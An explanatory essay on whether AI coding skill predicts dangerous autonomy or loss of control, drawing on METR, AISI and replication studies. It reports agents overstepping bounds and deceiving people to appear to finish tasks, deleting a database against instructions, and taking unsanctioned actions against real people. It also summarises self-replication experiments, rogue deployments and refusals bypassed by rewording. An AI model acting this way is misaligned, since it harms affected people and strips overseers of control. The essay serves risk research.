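# Whether AI coding ability predicts dangerous autonomy or loss of control

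## What does it mean to say that coding ability predicts loss of control?

AI coding agents write, run and repair software with little human help. They have improved fast, and people who study or govern AI disagree about whether the ability to build a large program alone is a warning sign that a system might also act against the people in charge of it, and whether those people could still stop it. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about words. People use "autonomy", "loss of control" and "predicts" in several senses, and a finding about one sense may not apply to another.

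### What a coding agent does

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly. Suppose a shop owner types in that invoices come out one cent too high. The model responds with a command to search the code for the function that adds up invoices. The scaffold runs the command and pastes the result into the model's next input. The model then writes a test that reproduces the error, and the test fails as expected when the scaffold runs it. The model changes the rounding rule, the scaffold runs the test again, and it passes. The model writes the owner a short summary and stops. In a large project, this loop repeats many hundreds of times.

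Coding ability is how well a system does software engineering, from fixing bugs to rebuilding whole programs. According to the *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. In MirrorCode, one of METR's tests, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without access to the original source code. Current agents can do this for programs that would take a person weeks. The same agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do. Progress is often summarized by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, it rose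 from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Autonomy, self-directed action and loss of control

Autonomy means carrying out long, many-step work without human help. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it almost identically, as "sustained goal-directed action without human intervention". The goal can come entirely from someone else. An agent that works on the invoice program for nine hours without asking its owner anything is highly autonomous and may be perfectly obedient.

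Self-directed action is action towards an aim, or by a means, that no person assigned or authorised. If the agent gets stuck on the rounding bug, finds a colleague's password in a configuration file and uses it to open the payments database, it is pursuing the owner's aim by an unauthorised means. If it copies customer records to an outside server when nothing in the task called for that, it is also pursuing an aim that nobody assigned. The definition doesn't require the agent to have wishes or intentions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses a similar distinction to classify actions in agents' logs. The operator or the environment fixes a set of permitted resources, and any action directed at a resource outside that set counts as an out-of-scope attempt, regardless of the reason for it.

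Agents seem to use unauthorised means far more often than they pursue unauthorised aims. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their bounds or deceived people to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system, and regaining that ability is very hard or impossible. This definition combines two others, which differ on whether regaining control must be difficult. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and doesn't mention whether they can regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, adds the condition that regaining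 control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The difference matters in practice. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, point out that on a broad reading of the EU wording, loss of control already happens. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing. Operator, an agent from OpenAI, bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. In both cases a person failed to "reliably direct" a system, and in neither was it hard to regain control. Stix and colleagues think that the drafters of the Code did not mean to cover such cases, and they propose to sort events along two dimensions: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. This gives three degrees:

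- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The database and the purchase belong here, and Stix and colleagues do not count them as loss of control.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually do it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the standard example.

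Stix and colleagues set the lower boundary at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage, adapted from a US government risk assessment. From the 130 works they reviewed, they could extract only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, eight of them Bounded and four Strict. The scheme provides useful vocabulary, but the measurement behind it is limited. They used one economic estimate for both dimensions, so their chart cannot show an event that is mild but irreversible.

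Definitions also differ on how control is lost. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines the measures meant to contain it. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both, along with a gradual form in which AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition most relevant to coding, since it concerns agents that write software inside an AI company. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes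 to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. This state can develop gradually as people accept individual changes, without any dramatic failure.

No catastrophic loss of control is on record, as Carlucci and colleagues note, so researchers cannot measure how well coding scores predict one. They instead use simulated scenarios, as in the loss-of-control score that Huang and colleagues built, or tests for single warning signs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the quality of those tests. Incidents in the Deviation class provide real data, but only about events that people managed to contain.

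### Three claims that sound alike

"Coding ability predicts loss of control" can stand for any of three claims, and evidence for one of them often gets credited to another.

The capability claim is that coding ability indicates how well a system can act autonomously in general. A system that can complete a software project requiring weeks of work can probably also handle other long tasks, such as running a business or carrying out a cyberattack. The claim does not cover what the system would choose to do. It could be tested by comparing systems' coding results with their results on tasks unlike coding.

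The danger claim is that coding ability indicates a higher chance of harmful self-directed action. This claim is about behaviour, so it could be false even if the capability claim were true. Models that code better might be better at everything and also better behaved, or their owners might watch them more closely.

The rule-out claim is that a system that codes badly cannot be dangerous in this way. A company that relies on it would skip further safety tests for any model below some coding score. This claim can be true even if the danger claim is false, because good coding ability could be necessary for this kind of danger without being sufficient for it.

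A car needs fuel to crash on the motorway at high speed. An empty tank rules the crash out, yet a full tank is a poor reason to expect one. If coding ability is necessary for loss of control in the same way, then low scores are reassuring and high scores only remove one obstacle. High scores would still carry some information. When danger requires coding ability, the rules of probability give

P(danger | codes well) = P(danger) / P(codes well).

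Even if a system must code well to be dangerous, knowing that it codes well does little to help predict danger once nearly all systems do. Suppose that two of 100 systems are dangerous, and both code well. If 20 of the 100 code well, learning that a system is one of them raises the chance that it is dangerous from 2% to 10%. If 95 code well, learning this raises the chance only to 2.1%.

Whether loss of control requires coding ability depends on how it is defined. An AI would plausibly need a lot of coding ability to actively escape from a company's servers, but it needs almost none for passive loss of control, in which people defer to an AI adviser until they cannot do without it.

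Two things can also go together because a third thing causes both. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm without causing it, because falling air pressure causes both. Similarly, more computing power and better training could improve a model's coding and, separately, its skill at deceiving people. Coding scores would then predict deceptive skill without contributing to it. Such forecasts would be reliable as long as the shared cause drove the changes in coding scores, but not if someone raised the scores another way, for instance by training a model intensively on programming exercises and little else. Removing the coding skill would leave the deceptive skill unchanged.

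People give good coding agents more access because they are useful, and more access means more chances for something to go wrong. This could also make incidents rise with coding scores, even if no model had become more prone to overstep.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

We can separate these paths by splitting risk into capability (what a system can do when it tries), propensity (what it tends to do when it has the choice), and opportunity (what permissions, monitoring and security let it do). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same division, arguing that loss of control requires capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives systems the opportunity to do so. It calls capability alone "not sufficient". Its seven example capabilities include deception, persuasion, evading oversight and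 making copies of oneself. Coding is not on the list, though programming skill plainly helps with some of them. Its example of opportunity is a system with access to cloud computing, which, unlike a customer service chatbot, has an opportunity to create new computing resources.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, METR's term for a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. In the terms above, the deployment would have fallen short on persistence.

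If all three factors have to be present, multiplying them is a natural first approximation. Suppose an agent works through a series of long tasks. Propensity is the chance, per task, that it attempts something harmful and unauthorised. Capability is the chance that it carries out such an attempt competently, and opportunity is the chance that its surroundings let a competent attempt take effect. The numbers that follow are invented.

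| Invented case | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity | Harmful events per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Capability fourfold, the rest unchanged | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Capability fourfold, propensity and opportunity halved | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Capability fourfold, opportunity tripled | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 24 |
| Capability fourfold, propensity zero | 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

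The same fourfold rise in capability multiplies the risk by four, twelve, one or zero, and the capability column alone is not enough to tell which. The chance of at least one harmful event also depends on the number of tasks. If tasks are independent and each carries risk r, that chance over 1,000 tasks is 1 − (1 − r)^1000, or about 18% for the older agent and 55% for the agent in the second row.

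In practice, the factors in the table affect one another. Capability can raise opportunity, since a more capable agent may find a way around a monitor that would have stopped a weaker one. Bouke splits the chance of an out-of-scope effect into the agent's disposition to attempt it and the environment's likelihood of letting it through, but cautions that this does not cleanly separate the two, because what an agent attempts depends on the openings and feedback it gets. The table also raises capability itself rather than a coding score, and people dispute how much of that capability coding ability accounts for. Every event in the last column is a harmful act that took effect, but people may still be able to regain control after such an act.

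### Three views

Three broad views compete in this debate.

People who hold the general-skill view think coding results reflect a broad ability to act that would be just as useful to an agent outside software. They therefore expect danger to rise as coding results improve.

The narrow-skill view is that AI systems do well at coding because they were trained heavily on tasks that a computer can easily check, so their coding results are weak evidence of how they would act on their own.

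On the joint-conditions view, coding ability provides part of the capability that loss of control would require, but risk also requires propensity and opportunity, which have to be assessed separately.

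## Why might a capable software engineer be a dangerous autonomous agent?

People who hold the general-skill view think that a system able to finish a large software project alone already has, or will soon get, most of what it would need to act against the people running it. This could be true even if programming isn't dangerous in itself. There are four arguments for the view. First, long programming jobs exercise skills that help with any long task. Second, some of what a system would have to do to escape human control is itself programming. Third, systems that write code can help build more capable successors. Fourth, people give useful coding agents broad permissions. These arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

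### Shared skills

An agent spends much of a nine-hour programming job on work other than writing code. It has to split the job into steps, pick tools, read error messages, work out which assumption was wrong and try again without losing sight of the goal. Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. An agent that regularly finishes very long tasks must therefore either make almost no mistakes or notice and repair them. Either ability would be as useful for running a fraud as for programming.

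Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made an early and fairly careful version of this inference in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon. They ran 13 models on 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine-learning research, and compared the results with the time skilled people needed. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. They credited the growth mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use, none of which is specific to programming.

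Kwa and colleagues measured AI time horizons partly out of concern that sufficiently capable AIs could develop weapons of mass destruction or replicate outside human control. They chose one month of human work, about 167 hours, as a threshold for forecasting. They wrote that a system with that horizon would intuitively be transformative, "potentially being proficient in capabilities that could threaten society with catastrophic harm". In a footnote, they generalized from software to other areas, writing that "given past correlations in different areas of AI performance", a system with a one-month horizon on software tasks "may be significantly generally capable".

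Their trend line reached one month between late 2028 and early 2031. In 2026 METR was already reporting agents that could recreate programs that would take people weeks to write, so the software part of the forecast may come true early, though that would not show whether the footnote is right.

Software tasks became a common stand-in for autonomy partly because a computer can grade them and an agent can do them entirely through text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, includes them in its autonomy tests, along with simplified versions of AI research and self-replication. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models almost never completed software tasks of an hour or more in late 2023, but did so over 40% of the time by mid-2025. AISI describes one group of its autonomy tasks as "skills upstream of hazardous capabilities". That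 description fits software tasks only if models can use the same skills outside software without new training for each field, which the shared-skills route also assumes.

### Direct use

For an AI system, escaping would consist largely of programming. A model is a set of files, called weights, that can run on any powerful enough machine with the right software. Copying it means moving those files and setting up a server, and cloud companies rent out computing power online. Many security flaws are programming errors, so being good at finding bugs helps an engineer find exploitable ones.

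Self-replication combines all of this. It matters for loss of control because nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point. People would have to disable every copy, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out. The direct-use route holds only if the software parts of such an escape are the hard parts, so that an agent able to do them would not get stuck on the rest.

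RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at AISI published in April 2025, tests the parts separately. It has four groups of tasks, and only some of the work in them is ordinary software engineering.

| Task group | Ordinary software work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Renting and configuring servers | Passing identity checks, earning money |
| Obtaining the model's weights | Locating and moving large files | Defeating the security around them |
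| Deploying a copy on new machines | Nearly all of it | Little |
| Persisting on those machines | Keeping a service running | Keeping access that the owner does not want it to have |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, according to Air and colleagues' summary of the original results. This is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts would meet it. AISI later tracked progress on 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 scored below 5% on them, and by summer 2025 two models scored above 60%.

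Real replication ability is hard to judge from these scores because the tasks were simplified and each model did them separately. In real replication, an agent would have to complete every stage in sequence. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. It would also have to avoid detection throughout.

AISI found that the strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money and struggled to deploy copies of themselves and persist. This is some evidence against the direct-use route. If performance depended mainly on coding ability, one might expect the opposite, because deployment is the closest of the four groups of tasks to ordinary software engineering. But the groups may not have been equally difficult, so I would not give the ranking much weight.

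In a 2025 study, Pan and colleagues gave a fairly small model direct access to a target machine, and the model copied itself there in 70% of attempts. Uuk and colleagues counted this study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. They rated the overall case "speculative".

### Replication tests in 2026

Newer tests combine the steps. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a cluster of machines that the agents already had permission to use. Each agent ran as a service and was told to keep that service available, but an automated process kept shutting down its running copies. Starting more copies in the same place did not help, so the agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process did not touch.

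Of the 21 model variants, 18 started new copies in at least some runs, but only seven ever completed the task. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed it 70% of the time. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash launched more than three copies in 80% of runs but solved the problem in only 20%. Many models could make copies but couldn't judge whether the copies were helping. Most of the models were old by then, and the test involved no theft or hacking. The task also more or less required copying, so the results are little evidence of what the agents would do unprompted.

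Air and colleagues tested a longer sequence. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and get the copy running. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an openly available model, one of Alibaba's Qwen series, instead. The results for three successive Claude models, leaving out runs in which the model refused, are worth looking at stage by stage:

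| Model | Took over the server | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

All three models could break in. The whole improvement came in the later steps, which were moving large files and getting complicated software to run on an unfamiliar machine. Those steps are ordinary engineering, so this result is the best evidence I know of for the direct-use route, though the three models surely differ in more than engineering skill. OpenAI's models also improved, from a 0% success rate with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

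Openly available models have copied their own weights to other machines. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave it a single instruction and did not intervene again. It copied itself from one machine to three others in succession, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes.

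The servers in these tests were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no further defences, and login details were stored where real applications rarely keep them. The agents also knew which server to attack. Refusals make a large difference to the figures too. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was about 15%. Refusals reflect a model's propensity, and they are not very dependable, since Air and colleagues found that describing the task differently could get past those of the Qwen models.

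The most recent results concern small models and cheap hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests that omitted some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Such replicators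 might take days to double in number, but they would have no central point where they could be switched off.

Since RepliBench, the question has shifted from whether models can do the separate steps of replication to whether they can complete the whole sequence against realistic defences. Meanwhile, AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from its safety thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays releases.

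### Research

Coding ability could also signal danger from future systems. If AI systems write the code that trains and tests their successors, a harmless system that codes well may speed up the development of a more capable and less controllable one.

In June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued for taking this seriously. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Clark thought AI systems might soon design, build and train more capable successors by themselves. In that case, he wrote, "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) described a progression from better chatbots to better coding agents to better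 autonomous agents, and reported that Clark saw self-improvement as the likely next step.

Automating AI research could weaken human control in two ways. First, faster development leaves people less time to test each model before the next one arrives. Second, a system that writes training code or safety tests for its successor can pass on its own faults, deliberately or not, in places where few people look. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected something like the first effect. They thought AI research would probably be substantially automated once time horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would bring systems with one-month horizons sooner.

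This argument depends on writing code being a large part of what limits AI research. If the main limits are instead computing power and good judgement about which experiments to run, then more code would speed up research much less.

### Access

A coding agent can act on its own output, whereas a chatbot that gives bad advice depends on a person to act on it. It is hard to make a coding agent useful without giving it this ability. It needs access to a command line and the company's code, and often to the network and passwords.

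Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) write in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that an agent that can send email, run commands or move money "can cause harms that a text-only chatbot cannot". A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but an email can't be recalled once the agent has sent it. Harm can also build up over a sequence of actions. Li and colleagues argue that agents become harder to monitor and correct as they grow more capable and get broader access to tools. Checking every command is tedious, and some coding tools have a mode that skips approval, which Air and colleagues used for their Qwen agents.

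AISI also found signs that agents are getting wider permissions outside software. It classified more than 1,000 public interfaces through which AI systems can use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading and analysing data. Agents with broad access can act without authorisation even when specialists run them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test with open internet access in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

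Wider access could make better AI coders more dangerous even if they are no more inclined to misbehave. This risk depends on people continuing to extend permissions as coding improves, and on monitoring failing to keep up.

### Why an agent would try

Even an agent with every relevant skill and broad access still has to attempt something harmful. Air and colleagues suggest that the training that produces good coding agents might also make such attempts more likely. AI companies train agents to pursue goals over increasingly long periods, and an agent is more likely to reach a distant goal if it keeps running, controls more resources and avoids shutdown. Training for long tasks could therefore reward self-preservation, even if nobody intended it.

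This prediction is theoretical, and the replication results do not yet support it. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication up to late 2025, although scores on its replication tests rose steeply. Air and colleagues acknowledge that current systems "may not yet possess persistent motivations to self-replicate".

### The weakest premise of each route

The argument from shared skills assumes that software engineering skills carry over to dangerous autonomous action. Uuk and colleagues call the step from completing tasks autonomously to having dangerous capabilities "plausible but unvalidated", because the studies they reviewed had not tested it. The skills may not carry over because the most valuable of them, noticing and repairing errors, depends on getting another try. A failed software test has almost no consequences for an agent, but an agent evading human control might trip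 an alarm on its first mistake, and the people it was evading would respond. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that very few of their tasks penalized single mistakes and that none involved other agents. Models did worse on the messier tasks in their collection, though they improved on those at a similar rate.

The direct-use route is weakest where a task requires more than software skill. Uuk and colleagues found no demonstration of sustained replication in which an agent had to acquire resources and evade detection, and the 2026 experiments by Air and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues did not provide one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, exploitable and powerful enough. A leading company's model would also have to steal or recreate its own weights. These obstacles may be shrinking, given Zhou and Freeman's findings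 on cheap devices. Defenders are also slow to notice intrusions, with Air and colleagues citing a median of 10 days for companies to detect one, while each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make.

The research route assumes that more code leads to faster research, which is doubtful. An eightfold rise in code shipped could mean that engineers are running far more experiments, or that they are producing a lot of code they would not have bothered to write before. Favaro and Clark's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even if research did speed up, this would threaten control only if people let testing and review fall behind.

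Coding scores predict how much access an agent has only as long as companies give better coding agents wider permissions, and companies can stop doing that without making any model worse at programming. A poor coding agent with the password to a company's production database may well do more damage than an excellent one confined to a sealed test environment.

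## What do software-engineering tests measure?

All of these arguments start from scores on coding tests. In most of these tests, an agent works alone on a programming task and submits a result that a computer checks. The tasks range from two-line repairs to whole programs, and some checks are much stricter than others, so two tests of "coding ability" can measure quite different things.

### Fixing a bug in an existing program

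OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, partly to measure autonomy, and it became a standard coding test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks autonomously as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety rules.

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from an issue (a bug report or request that the project's developers have since dealt with). The agent receives the issue's description and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that solves the problem. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The developers made a small fix, so the function now stops early if the username or password is missing.

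The agent never sees the tests used to judge its work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In the Django case, such a test might count database queries. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and should still pass after it, so they catch fixes that break something else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes. A score of 80% means the agent solved 400 of the 500 tasks.

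In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Often the hidden tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned. In one task, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another, the description mentions one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

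About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no correct solution could pass them, the highest score from correct solutions alone would be around 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. The issues and their solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and all three reproduced some solutions or descriptions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited one solution, including the line numbers, from only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a setting that the description didn't mention, but GPT-5.2 remembered it from Django's release notes and referred to it in its written reasoning.

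OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If the estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those have tests that accept incomplete solutions. To pass others, a model would need a lucky guess or some memory of the answer.

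A rise from 23% to 80% is too large for a few leaked solutions to explain, and OpenAI found much less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, so these problems don't mean that the agents can't program. But strict tests lower scores while leaks and weak tests raise them, so a gap of a few points between two good models is very weak evidence of which is the better programmer.

### Code that people would accept

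Professionals also expect code to do more than pass the tests. In a study published in March by METR (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Nearly all had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or with their own earlier decisions, so METR scaled the AI results to this baseline. A model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower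 than scores from the automated tests. Maintainers objected to the style of some changes, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions. Other changes broke existing code or did not solve the problem, even though they had passed every test.

METR did not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but this evidence disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

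Some of these objections matter more than others for loss of control. An agent copying itself to another machine wouldn't need its code to pass review, so messy code would be good enough if it ran. Breaking other code would be a bigger problem for the agent, because that is how people would notice something was wrong.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them into the official code. Anthropic reported in November that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison.

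MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test that METR developed with Epoch AI, has much larger tasks than SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks can take a person weeks, whereas the human solutions in METR's sample of SWE-bench Verified changed about 17 lines of code on average. MirrorCode's tasks are also unusually clear, because the original program defines what the new one should do. Anyone can check the copy by giving both programs the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Success on MirrorCode is good evidence that an agent can keep a big project coherent, but much weaker evidence that it could decide what was worth building.

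### How the time horizon works

A score of 49% on one benchmark cannot be compared with a score of 80% on another, and a benchmark stops being informative once agents solve nearly all of its tasks. Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, which addresses the comparison problem by placing all models on a scale of human working time. They calculate it in four steps.

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them. They have about five years of experience on average, work with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and earn bonuses for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
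2. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR also checks for attempts that passed by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for a task of any length. It is a logistic curve, which has an S shape, drawn against the logarithm of task length. This means that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from four to eight.
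4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

The formula for the curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the chance is one half, whatever β is.

Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes and found that it had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes. These numbers give a β of almost exactly 1, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + t/h). For a task four times its horizon, just under four hours long, the curve implies a chance of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

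| Length of task | Compared with the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | a quarter | 80% |
| 1 hour | equal | 50% |
| 2 hours | twice | 33% |
| 4 hours | four times | 20% |
| 16 hours | sixteen times | 6% |

An agent's success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at its time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon will occasionally finish a task that takes a person two days.

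Agents often get the same result each time they attempt a task, so the 20% is not a one-in-five chance on every attempt. If it were, ten attempts would produce at least one success 89% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the tasks in that last group.

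The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

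### The trend, and a test that ran out of hard tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, faster than the original estimate of every seven months. The table gives that release's estimates for three models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

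| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

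In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a horizon of about 24 hours. By March she thought this was far too low. In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a collection with much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

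The intervals in the table get wider because the test was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 few were left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. People had been timed on only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

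With so few hard tasks, small decisions in the analysis have large effects on the estimates. Switching to the larger collection of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. The table's three January estimates predate this correction and may be somewhat high.

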